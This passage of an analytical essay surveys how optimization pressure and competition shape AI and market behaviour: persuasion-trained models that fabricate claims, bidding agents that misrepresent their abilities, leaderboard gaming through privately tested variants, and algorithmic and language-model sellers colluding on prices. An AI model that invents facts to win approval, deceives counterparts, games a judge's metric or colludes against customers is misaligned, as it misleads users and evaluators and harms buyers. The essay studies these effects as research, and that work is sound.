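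The simulated customers saw the pitches but not the product descriptions, so they couldn't check the pitches for accuracy. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the original listing. An invented detail like this could win a sale, and nobody could penalize it. As with the teacher who has no inspector, some show is to be expected. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more and penalize fabrications, and they call for incentives that account for social harms. Their results therefore support the default reading of "inevitable" but do not test the strong one.

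El and Zou also don't show that competition caused the change. Both texts in each training pair came from the same model, and no competing seller adapted its pitch in response. A model trained to raise one customer's rating of one text would have had much the same incentive. El and Zou did not train such a model for comparison, so their experiment can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of seeking approval.

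### One persuader, with and without a penalty

Later work has found a similar effect without any rival. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor had three turns and a fixed list of evidence to convince a juror, played by another language model. Nobody spoke for the defence. The reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's estimated probability of conviction rose.

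When a stubborn juror's belief started at 10%, the 8-billion-parameter model raised it by an average of 37 percentage points before training and 86 after. The model's invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. Honest techniques such as logical argument also tended to accompany larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether invented claims were true, later versions were worse at recognizing the fabrications. But training the models to spot fabrications hardly reduced their misconduct, even though they learned to do it almost perfectly. Describing the forbidden techniques and providing honest examples helped at first, but the benefit faded as training for persuasion continued.

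A penalty worked better. Another language model checked each trial for 11 kinds of misconduct, such as false information and threats, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 points for each kind it found. The prosecutor earned 0.9 points for moving the stubborn juror all the way to certainty. The number of kinds of misconduct per trial fell by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. Persuasion still improved, by 27% and 26%, but much less than without the penalty. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model gave better results for both misconduct and persuasion.

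The penalty may explain part of the remaining misconduct because it counted each kind only once per trial. A prosecutor that had invented one fact could invent five more without increasing the penalty. The same judge model supplied the penalty and measured the results, so some of the improvement could reflect wording that the judge failed to catch, which would be another case of gaming the metric.

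In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Ying and colleagues had language-model agents bid against real rivals for contracts and rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. But more deception doesn't always help. In the bidding scenarios of *Evolving Deception* (2026), some of the strongest bidders won 80% of the time when their instructions did not mention deception and 66% when the instructions allowed it. Neither result compares the same agents with and without rivals, so it is unclear how much competition adds to the effect of optimization alone.

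### Twenty-seven chances to be lucky

AI developers also compete on a shared metric when they try to top public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, anyone can enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means users prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time.

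Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants under anonymous labels and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, while academic laboratories tested none during the period studied. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

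Suppose that 27 variants are equally good. Each variant's measured score is right on average but varies with luck in the votes, with a standard deviation of σ. The chance that at least one score is more than 2σ too high is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest score is 2.0σ too high, so the developer gains that much without improving anything.

For a model with n votes against equally good opponents, σ is roughly 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. Choosing the best of 27 therefore adds about 22 points at 1,000 votes and 13 at 3,000.

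If the developer must publish all 27 scores, readers can see that the top one is the luckiest of many. The average of the 27 has no upward bias, and its noise is about a fifth of σ. Ranking the developer by this average would remove the gain from extra entries, but it would be unfair if the variants really differed in quality. The leaderboard could instead collect fresh votes on the chosen variant and ignore the old ones.

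Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can gain from ordinary noise alone by entering a model several times and keeping the best score.

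The size of the gain was also disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The operators objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points that the formula above gives for 50 equally good variants.

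The operators also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test models privately and that the policy had been public since March 2024. The policy (LMSYS, 2024) did provide for sending the results privately to the developer and then removing the model from the site. But the operators promised only after the criticism to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants.

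### Better models or more pleasing ones

The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes luck from real differences between variants and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This answers the complaint about noise well. But the "best" variant here is the one that wins the most votes, and voters may reward showiness as well as quality. Collecting more votes reduces the luck in a score but doesn't remove any advantage from showiness.

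Llama 4 illustrates the difference. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was customized to optimize for human preference. They then added the publicly downloadable version separately.

Training on data from the site may have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues increased the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show that scores on the live site would rise as much.

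The rules have changed several times since the dispute. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) began to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. A developer who tested only 10 avoided the label and could still expect 77% of the gain from luck that testing 27 variants would bring. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 2025, which applies the label "preliminary" to any model first tested anonymously until it has enough fresh votes.

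New votes reduce the effect of luck only gradually. If 3,000 old votes put a model 13 points too high, adding 2,000 new ones still leaves it about 8 points too high on average. Discarding the old votes would remove the error immediately.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also requires a developer who wants a score before a model's official release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released model is different, the site removes it from the leaderboard until it has been tested again.

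Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. In late October 2026, the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allowed developers to test several variants and receive the results privately.

The operators have also corrected metrics that rewarded the wrong behaviour. One score for AI agents gave credit when a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so making more mistakes created more chances to earn credit, and a model that got everything right earned none. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge. The next month it added a leaderboard for problems such as unauthorized actions and false reports that a task is complete. The leaderboard is a new feature in Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, and it helps if models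 can improve their results with less effort by doing honest work than by faking it.

### The Ladder

Competitions with a fixed set of hidden questions have a different weakness, because teams learn something about the answers from each score. Suppose a competition has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions. A team submits 100 random answer sheets, reverses every answer on the sheets that score below 50%, and then combines all 100 sheets by majority vote. The combined sheet gets about 60% of the hidden questions right, but the same method would do no better than a coin toss on new questions.

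*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that limits this leakage. It shows a team a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the team sees its old score. With a margin of 3 percentage points, hardly any of the 100 random sheets produces a new score, so the team has almost nothing to combine. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard stays accurate even when teams base new submissions on earlier feedback. The method also worked well on submissions from a real competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests.

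A team with several accounts can collect more feedback than the rules intend. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden examples the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. If one entrant had 27 accounts, the organizer would need about 27 times as many examples, unless the organizer could identify who owned each account and limit every entrant to one.

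## Auctions and prices set by learning algorithms

The Ladder keeps a leaderboard accurate no matter how cleverly a team uses its scores, but few rules have such a broad guarantee. Most results proved about auctions and markets hold only if the participants play a particular equilibrium. Companies with expert advisers have sometimes played a different one. Software that learns by trial and error now does much of the bidding and pricing, and it may not reach the intended equilibrium either.

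### Spectrum sales

In 1990 New Zealand sold radio spectrum in second-price auctions, the format in which Vickrey proved that honest bidding is a dominant strategy. One winner bid $7 million and paid $5,000. The economist Paul Klemperer includes this case in *Auctions* among sales that went "disastrously wrong".

The auction went badly for the government, but the bidder may have followed the theory exactly. The licence went to the company that offered the most for it, and the price was low because nobody else offered much. A reserve price of $1 million would have raised 200 times as much from this bidder. New Zealand soon began making winners pay their own bids, but that would not necessarily have brought in $7 million here, because a company that expected weak competition would have offered less.

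Bidders in Germany's 1999 mobile-phone spectrum auction found a way to avoid competing. The government sold ten blocks of spectrum in an ascending auction, in which bidding continues in rounds until nobody raises an offer. Each new bid on a block had to be at least 10% higher than the last, and only two companies were serious contenders. According to Klemperer's *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002), Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Adding 10% to 18.18 million gives almost exactly 20 million. Its rival, T-Mobil, took these bids as an offer to divide the market. T-Mobil then bid 20 million on the first five blocks and left the others to Mannesmann, and the auction ended after two rounds.

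Neither company had much reason to break the truce, because bidding on its rival's blocks would likely have prompted the rival to bid on its blocks in return. They were arguably in an equilibrium, though the government wanted a different one.

Bidders in several American auctions signalled by putting lot numbers, and in some cases phone numbers, in the final digits of their bids. Regulators later made bidders choose from preset amounts, which left no spare digits for messages. Klemperer suggests a more thorough change, the Anglo-Dutch auction, in which the price rises openly until two bidders remain and each then makes one sealed final offer. Since nobody can respond to a final offer, neither bidder can threaten to punish the other for competing.

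Such rules work only if enough bidders turn up. Another German sale attracted three bidders for three blocks, and each block sold for the tiny reserve price.

### How a Q-learning program chooses a bid

Unlike the German companies, the bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz's *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) could not understand or reason about each other's position. They were two simple programs competing for an item worth 1 to each of them, with bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each program was equally likely to win a tie.

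The programs used Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. Each program keeps an estimate, for every possible bid, of how much it will gain in total if it makes that bid now and the best-looking bid in every later auction. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. In the main experiment, the chance of a random bid started at 2.5% and faded towards zero. The estimates also started deliberately too high, so that each program would try many bids before settling on one.

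After each auction, the program updates the estimate for the bid it has just made:

new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × (gain + 0.99 × highest estimate).

The 0.05 is the learning rate, which determines how quickly new results replace old ones. The 0.99 is the discount factor, which makes a gain in the next auction count slightly less than the same gain now.

Suppose both programs have been bidding 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and gains 0.70 when it does, for an average of 0.35. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady 0.35 per auction adds up to 35, so the estimate for 0.30 is about 35. One program now tries 0.35, for which its estimate is 33. It wins and gains 0.65, and the new estimate is

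0.95 × 33 + 0.05 × (0.65 + 0.99 × 35) ≈ 33.1.

A single win barely changes the estimate. After about 40 such wins it passes 35, and the program switches to bidding 0.35.

Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning finds the best strategy when a single program faces an environment with fixed rules. The proof doesn't extend to two programs that learn from each other, because each program's rival keeps changing. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (2026) makes a similar point about advertisers' bidding software, which researchers understand well when competing bids don't react to it, but much less well when rival programs adapt.

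### Why the payment rule changed what the programs learned

In a single first-price or second-price auction, competition should push both bids up to 0.95. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions in each run. In the second-price auctions, the programs settled on 0.95. In the first-price auctions, they settled on a range of much lower bids, and the seller received 0.24 on average.

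The low bids were a failure only in the sense that collusion is, because they moved money from the seller to the bidders. They wasted no value, since the item was worth 1 to whichever program won it. Welfare was therefore the same in both formats if the seller's revenue is counted.

The theory of repeated games did not predict this difference. Bidders can collude with a grim trigger, where both bid the minimum until one deviates and 0.95 afterwards. With these 19 possible bids, that is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.49 in a first-price auction or 0.51 in a second-price one, so the format should hardly matter for this strategy. Bidders can also take turns winning. In a second-price auction, the designated winner can bid 0.95 and still pay only 0.05, while the other bidder has almost nothing to gain by interfering. Taking turns then works with a discount factor as low as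 0.03, so second-price auctions should be more vulnerable to collusion. But these programs kept no record of past auctions apart from their estimates, so they could not follow a strategy such as taking turns.

Banchio and Skrzypacz favour the explanation that a first-price winner gains by winning as narrowly as possible. Suppose again that both programs bid 0.30 and one moves up to 0.35. The other starts losing, its estimates fall, and it tries different bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each program now averages only 0.325 per auction. The first program has not used 0.30 recently, so its estimate for that bid is still near 35, and the program soon returns to it. If the other does too, the cycle starts again.

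In a second-price auction, a program that outbids a rival's 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. It has no reason to stay just above its rival, so when the rival searches for a winning bid, both are likely to end up bidding much more. Once both bid 0.95, a program that tries a lower bid loses, and the other gains nothing by lowering its own. In a first-price auction, the other would lower its bid too, because it could still win and would pay less.

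Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested three other explanations:

- Second-price auctions have a dominant strategy, which might be easier to learn. But the programs also bid competitively when the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids, mostly the lower one. That format has no dominant strategy.
- Fewer of the possible higher bids are profitable in a first-price auction, so random trials might miss them. But allowing the programs to try only neighbouring bids made little difference.
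- Low bids might be harder to discover in a second-price auction. But when the programs started at 0.40, they still moved up to 0.95 as long as they experimented enough.

When the researchers added an artificial pull towards lower bids, collusion appeared in second-price auctions as well. This supports their explanation, although the added pull did not exactly match the incentive in a first-price auction.

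Setting a minimum price or adding a bidder did not eliminate collusion. With a reserve price of 0.20, first-price bids rose but remained below the competitive level. A third bidder made collusion harder at a discount factor of 0.99, but collusion returned when the researchers raised the factor to 0.999.

### Telling bidders what would have won

Changing the feedback solved the problem in these experiments. The new feedback included the lowest bid that would have won, not just whether the program had won. The programs could then calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update all their estimates at once.

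When both programs bid 0.35, each now calculates that 0.30 would have lost, so its estimate for 0.30 falls and the programs have no incentive to return to that bid. In 500 runs, first-price bids rose almost to the competitive level, with many at 0.90. Google began giving bidders this information when it changed its auction format in 2019, and *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026) cites Google's Ad Manager as an auction where bidders receive full feedback.

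Whether this remedy works depends on how the software uses the disclosed information. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs with a memory of recent bids might use it to collude by monitoring each other and taking turns winning.

### More bidders, or different software

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low first-price bids among Q-learning programs. But the collusion was not robust when the programs' settings differed, and it disappeared when they met other common learning algorithms. Even without collusion, first-price auctions could earn less than second-price auctions in equilibrium, if competition was weak and bidders sought the highest return on each dollar spent.

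In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2026) varied many conditions at once to see which mattered most. The first experiment covered ten features of Q-learning auctions, including the format, the number of bidders, the discount factor and the feedback, in 1,024 runs of 100,000 auctions. Increasing the number of bidders from two to four raised revenue by an amount equal to 21.3% of average revenue. Changing the format barely affected revenue, which averaged 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones.

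The importance of extra bidders fits older theory. Jeremy Bulow and Klemperer proved in 1996 that, under fairly general conditions, a seller gains more from attracting one more bidder than from setting the ideal reserve price. In the earlier example of two bidders with values between zero and $100, the best reserve price raises the seller's average revenue from about $33 to about $42, while adding a third bidder instead, with no reserve price, raises it to $50.

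Rawat's average effect of format is near zero because the effect changes direction with the number of bidders. The estimates imply that first-price auctions earned about 0.06 more than second-price ones with two bidders and about 0.05 less with four. Feedback also had a different effect, with programs that updated all their estimates after each auction producing revenue about 0.07 lower on average than programs that updated only one. These averages cover a wide range of settings, including programs that ignored the future. Rawat's programs also experimented far more than those of Banchio and Skrzypacz, starting with random bids and continuing to experiment for 90% of each run. The earlier results may be correct for their own setting, but a platform cannot assume that they apply to its customers' software.

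Other experiments replaced Q-learning with LinUCB, Thompson sampling or pacing programs. LinUCB favours bids that it has tried less often. Thompson sampling draws a plausible guess of each bid's payoff from past data and chooses the bid with the highest guess. Pacing programs raise or lower their bids to spend a budget at a steady rate, as advertising software often does, rather than looking for the most profitable bid.

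| Bidding software | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | First-price compared with second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | 0.819 | 0.813 | +1% |
| Q-learning, changing values | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11% |
| LinUCB | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.486 | 0.532 | −9% |
| Pacing, adjusted after each payment | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9% |
| Pacing, adjusted for total over- or underspending | 4,109 | 3,193 | +29% |

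The pacing experiments used a different scale for values, so only the percentages are comparable across the whole table. Second-price auctions earned more with most of the learning programs, while first-price auctions earned more with both kinds of pacing. In the last row, second-price auctions earned 22% less than first-price ones, so a seller who chose the wrong format could lose about a fifth of the revenue.

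Rawat does not try to explain how the programs produced these results. A likely reason for the reversal is that a pacing program with plenty of money doesn't search for the lowest winning bid. If two such programs bid 0.90 and 0.60, the seller gets 0.90 in a first-price auction and 0.60 in a second-price one. In line with this, the advantage of first-price auctions in the last row came mainly from runs with large budgets. When budgets were tight, revenue was similar in both formats.

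Advertisers' budgets affected revenue far more than the auction format did. Quadrupling budgets raised revenue by 94% of its average with the first pacing method and 72% with the second. A seller who saw low bids and suspected collusion might therefore change the format or the feedback when the real cause was small budgets.

### High prices with and without threats

Sellers' programs can keep prices up, just as bidders' programs keep bids down. The usual starting point is a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello. They had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for two competing firms. Unlike Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders, these programs could base each price on recent prices. They learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a while by cutting its price too, and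 then both gradually returned to high prices.

This threat makes undercutting unattractive, as the milder version of the grim trigger does. But prices can also stay high because the programs have not experimented enough to learn that undercutting is profitable. Rawat reports that Calvano and colleagues later called the first kind of collusion genuine and the second spurious.

Customers pay too much whether the collusion is spurious or sustained by learned punishment, but the remedies may differ. More experimentation should break up spurious collusion, because a program that tries a lower price will earn more. Where programs have learned to punish price cuts, that gain will be short-lived. Researchers disagree about how many published results show genuine collusion. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites two groups who showed that too little experimentation can produce prices that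 look collusive.

Researchers can tell the two apart by forcing one program to cut its price and watching how the others respond. But the two categories don't cover every case. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's study, the bidders had no strategy for punishing anyone, yet their first-price bids stayed low in a run of 100 million auctions in which they never stopped experimenting.

Removing the ability to threaten may not be enough either. Rawat describes a 2025 result by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues about two competing sellers. One uses a standard learning algorithm that does at least as well over time as any fixed price would have. If the other maximizes its own revenue, prices can come close to the monopoly level, even though neither seller's strategy includes a threat.

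Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that the interaction between programs matters in real markets too. Lee notes that where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

### Language models as sellers

Language models start with general knowledge about markets, so they may not need thousands of trials to learn that a price war is costly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profits. When the agents could exchange private messages, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

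Banning private messages did not stop the agents from coordinating, because they could still match one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion but does not report the prices, so the harm is hard to judge. Sellers with equal costs and identical products would also match prices under perfect competition, when the price falls to the wholesale cost.

In Lee's study, four sellers with costs of 1 set prices for similar products over 200 rounds. They could see all prices from the last 20 rounds but could not communicate. If all four charged the competitive price of 1.33, each would earn a profit of 0.08 per round. If all four charged the monopoly price of 2.05, each would earn 0.20. If one seller charged 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05, it would earn 0.34 and the others would earn 0.08 each.

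The sellers were the cheapest current models from four companies, with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times and measured how much of the extra profit from monopoly pricing the sellers captured in the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Share of extra monopoly profit | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
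| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

GPT's figure is negative because in most runs its sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers, not because the sellers competed hard. Gemini's sellers also priced too high in four of their 20 runs. They all opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half of what they would have made by competing. Lee's demand formula implies that one seller could have raised its profit from 0.03 to 0.44 by cutting its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 3.00. In their notes, the agents called the 3.00 price a stable cooperative equilibrium, but it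 was not an equilibrium, and both customers and sellers lost from it.

Sellers rarely retaliated against undercutting, even when high prices were profitable. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. DeepSeek sellers benefited from this. In markets with two Gemini sellers, they charged an average of 1.79 against Gemini's 1.85 and captured 87% of the extra monopoly profit, compared with Gemini's 59%. Early in the game, however, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to about half of new undercuts by cutting their prices. Sellers may therefore have had some reason to expect a price war, even if the threat had mostly gone by the time prices settled.

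It is unclear whether a regulator could restore competition by requiring firms to buy software from different suppliers. With one seller of each kind, customers received 94% of the benefit of moving from monopoly to competitive prices, but mixing Gemini and Claude produced the most collusive market. Across all combinations, sellers captured 31% of the extra profit in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most differences for particular combinations also become statistically uncertain after correcting for the number of comparisons.

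Lee used one set of instructions and expects the ranking of models to change as companies release new ones. Stronger models might avoid freezing at 3.00, but the experiment doesn't test whether that skill would make them better at competing or better at colluding.

### When traders know too much

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on a different problem, the double auction, in which the traders themselves lose when a worthwhile sale fails to happen. Three buyers and three sellers each named a price once. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the buyer bid at least as much as the seller asked.

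In one version, the agents had rankings of the buyers by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they also had everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows the share of the greatest possible gain from trade that five of the ten models achieved.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
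| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The agents with exact information lost these gains by asking for too much, not by pairing the wrong people. For GPT-5.1, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, the pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible gain. Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and the seller's cost is $40. A buyer who knows the cost may offer only $50, while a seller who knows the value asks for $70, so they miss a trade that would have gained them $40 between them. If they know less about each other, they may name more cautious prices, such as an offer of $65 and an asking price of $55, and trade at $60.

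For Grok 4.7, publishing the traders' values increased the loss from 2.6% to 37.9%. This is the opposite of what a designer might expect from Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, in which private information causes the loss. If everybody's values and costs are public, there is an equilibrium in which all the worthwhile trades take place at one price. But double auctions still have bad equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the traders will choose. The disclosure rule made a poor outcome more likely in practice, while a rule that revealed less worked well with the same agents.

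With more information, several models completed more trades when the least valuable worthwhile trade offered only a small gain. When that trade offered a large gain, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades and the tenth completed the same number. Exact information also reduced the average gain in all six pairings of different models that Erdogan and colleagues tested, by between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points.

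The chance to reply also made a difference. In a separate experiment, one buyer and one seller exchanged offers, and the researchers scored each pair on whether they agreed and how evenly they split the gain. With six messages, exact information improved the results of seven of the ten models. A buyer whose first offer is too low can raise it, which the one-shot double auction doesn't allow.

Another option is to give the exact values to a mediator. When two agents traded several kinds of goods directly, they did better with rankings than with exact values. When a mediator proposed trades that maximized the total gain and both agents could refuse, exact values led to nearly ideal results. But the researchers gave the mediator the true values. A real mediator would have to ask the traders for them, which would bring back the problem of private information.

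## Learning agents in shared environments, with and without added rules

Learning programs in auctions and markets always act under somebody's rules, so experiments there can only compare one set of rules with another. Social dilemmas allow a more direct test of whether failure is inevitable. Researchers can observe how agents behave without added rules, then introduce contracts, mediators or a record of past behaviour for the same kinds of agents and see whether the results improve.

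### Learning to fight over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues had two programs collect apples in a simple video game called Gathering. Each apple was worth one point and grew back after a while. A player could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other player for a set time. Hitting a rival earned no points but left the shooter alone with the apples. The programs used a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each action from what the player can see.

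The agents learned to shoot often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and much less when apples were plentiful. If apples grew back fast enough, one player couldn't collect them all, so it had nothing to gain by removing the other. This fits Alexander's claim that abundance holds back destructive competition.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased a prey animal. When either caught it, each wolf nearby received a reward, which was larger if both were there. The wolves hunted together more often when the researchers raised the bonus for a joint catch.

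Gathering and Wolfpack can both have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but programs with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that in Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Greater capability therefore helped the programs learn whichever behaviour was harder. This counts against any general rule that more capable optimizers do more damage or that they cooperate more.

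In both of these games, programs that gave more weight to future rewards defected more, whereas under a grim trigger, players who care more about the future are more willing to cooperate. The programs in Gathering probably defected more because shooting a rival takes time now and brings rewards only later, when the rival is gone.

### A commons that collapses and recovers

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve similar learners in a larger orchard. A missing apple had a 10% chance of growing back at each step if more than four others were nearby, 5% with three or four, and 1% with one or two. If none were nearby, it could not grow back until the game restarted. A program alone on a small map learned to leave enough apples for the future.

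At first the group of twelve players wandered at random and collected nearly as many apples as they ever would. Over about 900 games they got better at finding apples, and then they began to strip the orchard bare, which left them much less to harvest. At the worst point, around game 1,500, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

The harvest then recovered because the players learned to shoot one another with a beam. A hit removed a player for 25 steps, so fewer players were picking at any time and the apples could grow back. The harvest eventually rose slightly above its starting level. When the researchers took away the beam, the players often exhausted the apples before the game ended.

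In another version only one player could shoot. That player took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven depleted the rest of the orchard. When everyone could shoot, walls with a single entrance made territories easier to defend and results more unequal. On a map where one walled area was richer than the others, the player who was most successful early on stayed ahead.

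Nobody wrote a rule about harvesting, so these results show that a group can sometimes escape a tragedy of the commons by trial and error. But the players needed the beam, which the researchers had provided, and they used it wastefully. Late in training, a player did better by adopting a strategy that used the beam, whatever the others did. The group's harvest would have been largest if seven of the players had not used it.

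### Paying a neighbour to clean the river

Researchers still use games of this kind, and *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides versions that run much faster. Others have changed the rules. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets learners sign contracts in five environments. In one of them, Cleanup, apples grow only if a nearby river is clean, but cleaning it earns nothing. Selfish learners all pick apples and leave the river dirty. Under a contract, the other players give whoever cleans the river up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste removed.

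The other environments were a prisoner's dilemma, an investment game, an orchard like Perolat's and a road on which cars can delay an ambulance. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step it spends on the road, while a car loses 1. If seven cars each wait one step to save the ambulance a step, they lose 7 points in total and the ambulance saves 100. Selfish drivers won't wait without getting something in return, but the ambulance can give them enough points to make up for their loss and still be better off.

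Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in groups of two, four and eight players. One player proposed a contract, and it took effect only if everyone accepted. They compared this with selfish learners without contracts, selfish learners who could give each other points, and a central controller trained to maximize the group's total. Contracts usually matched or beat the controller, and in most cases they did far better than selfish learning with or without gifts. Gifts don't change a game's equilibria, because nobody has to give one and the giver is always left with less.

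Matching the controller does not prove that the groups reached the best possible result, because the controller also had to learn, and the number of possible combined actions grew exponentially with the number of players. Contracts did worse than no contracts in one case, the two-player orchard, which had enough apples for both players and so hardly any dilemma to solve.

Even with contracts available, learners trained in the standard way performed poorly in the more complex versions of Cleanup and the orchard, probably because they had to judge contracts before they knew how to play under them. The researchers got better results by first training the learners under randomly chosen contracts, then teaching them which ones to propose and accept.

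Christoffersen and colleagues also proved that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total payoff. This rules out the bad equilibria that remain under the theorem of Tewolde and colleagues. The result holds because the proposer can keep the whole gain from a contract and so wants to make that gain as large as possible. Suppose two players would each get 1 without a contract and 2 with one. The proposer can demand a signing fee of 1 and finish with 3, while the other player finishes with 1, the same as without a contract.

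The result depends on demanding conditions. The contract must include a way to detect who broke it, and only one player may propose. If several can, a player may waste value while trying to get a better deal later. The computer applied the payments directly to the players' scores, so nobody could refuse to pay. In the experiments, the researchers also wrote a separate menu of contracts for each game, which required knowing in advance which action was harmful. In the orchard, for example, players could choose the size of a fine for eating an apple that had fewer than four others around it.

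### Six language models and four dilemmas

A reinforcement learner has to be built for particular rules, so it is hard to say what "the same" agent would do under different ones. Because language models can read a description of any rules and act on it, Tewolde and colleagues could compare repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts using the same six models in the same four games.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If both name $5, each earns $5, but a seller who undercuts to $4 earns $6 and leaves the other with $2. Each then has a reason to keep undercutting the other until both name $2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money, and a business owner decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the investor pays and the owner shares, but the owner always does better by keeping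 the returns, so the investor holds back and each gets 4. In the public goods game, three players can each contribute 1 unit to a pool. The pool grows by half and is split equally, so a contributor gets back only half a unit from their own contribution.

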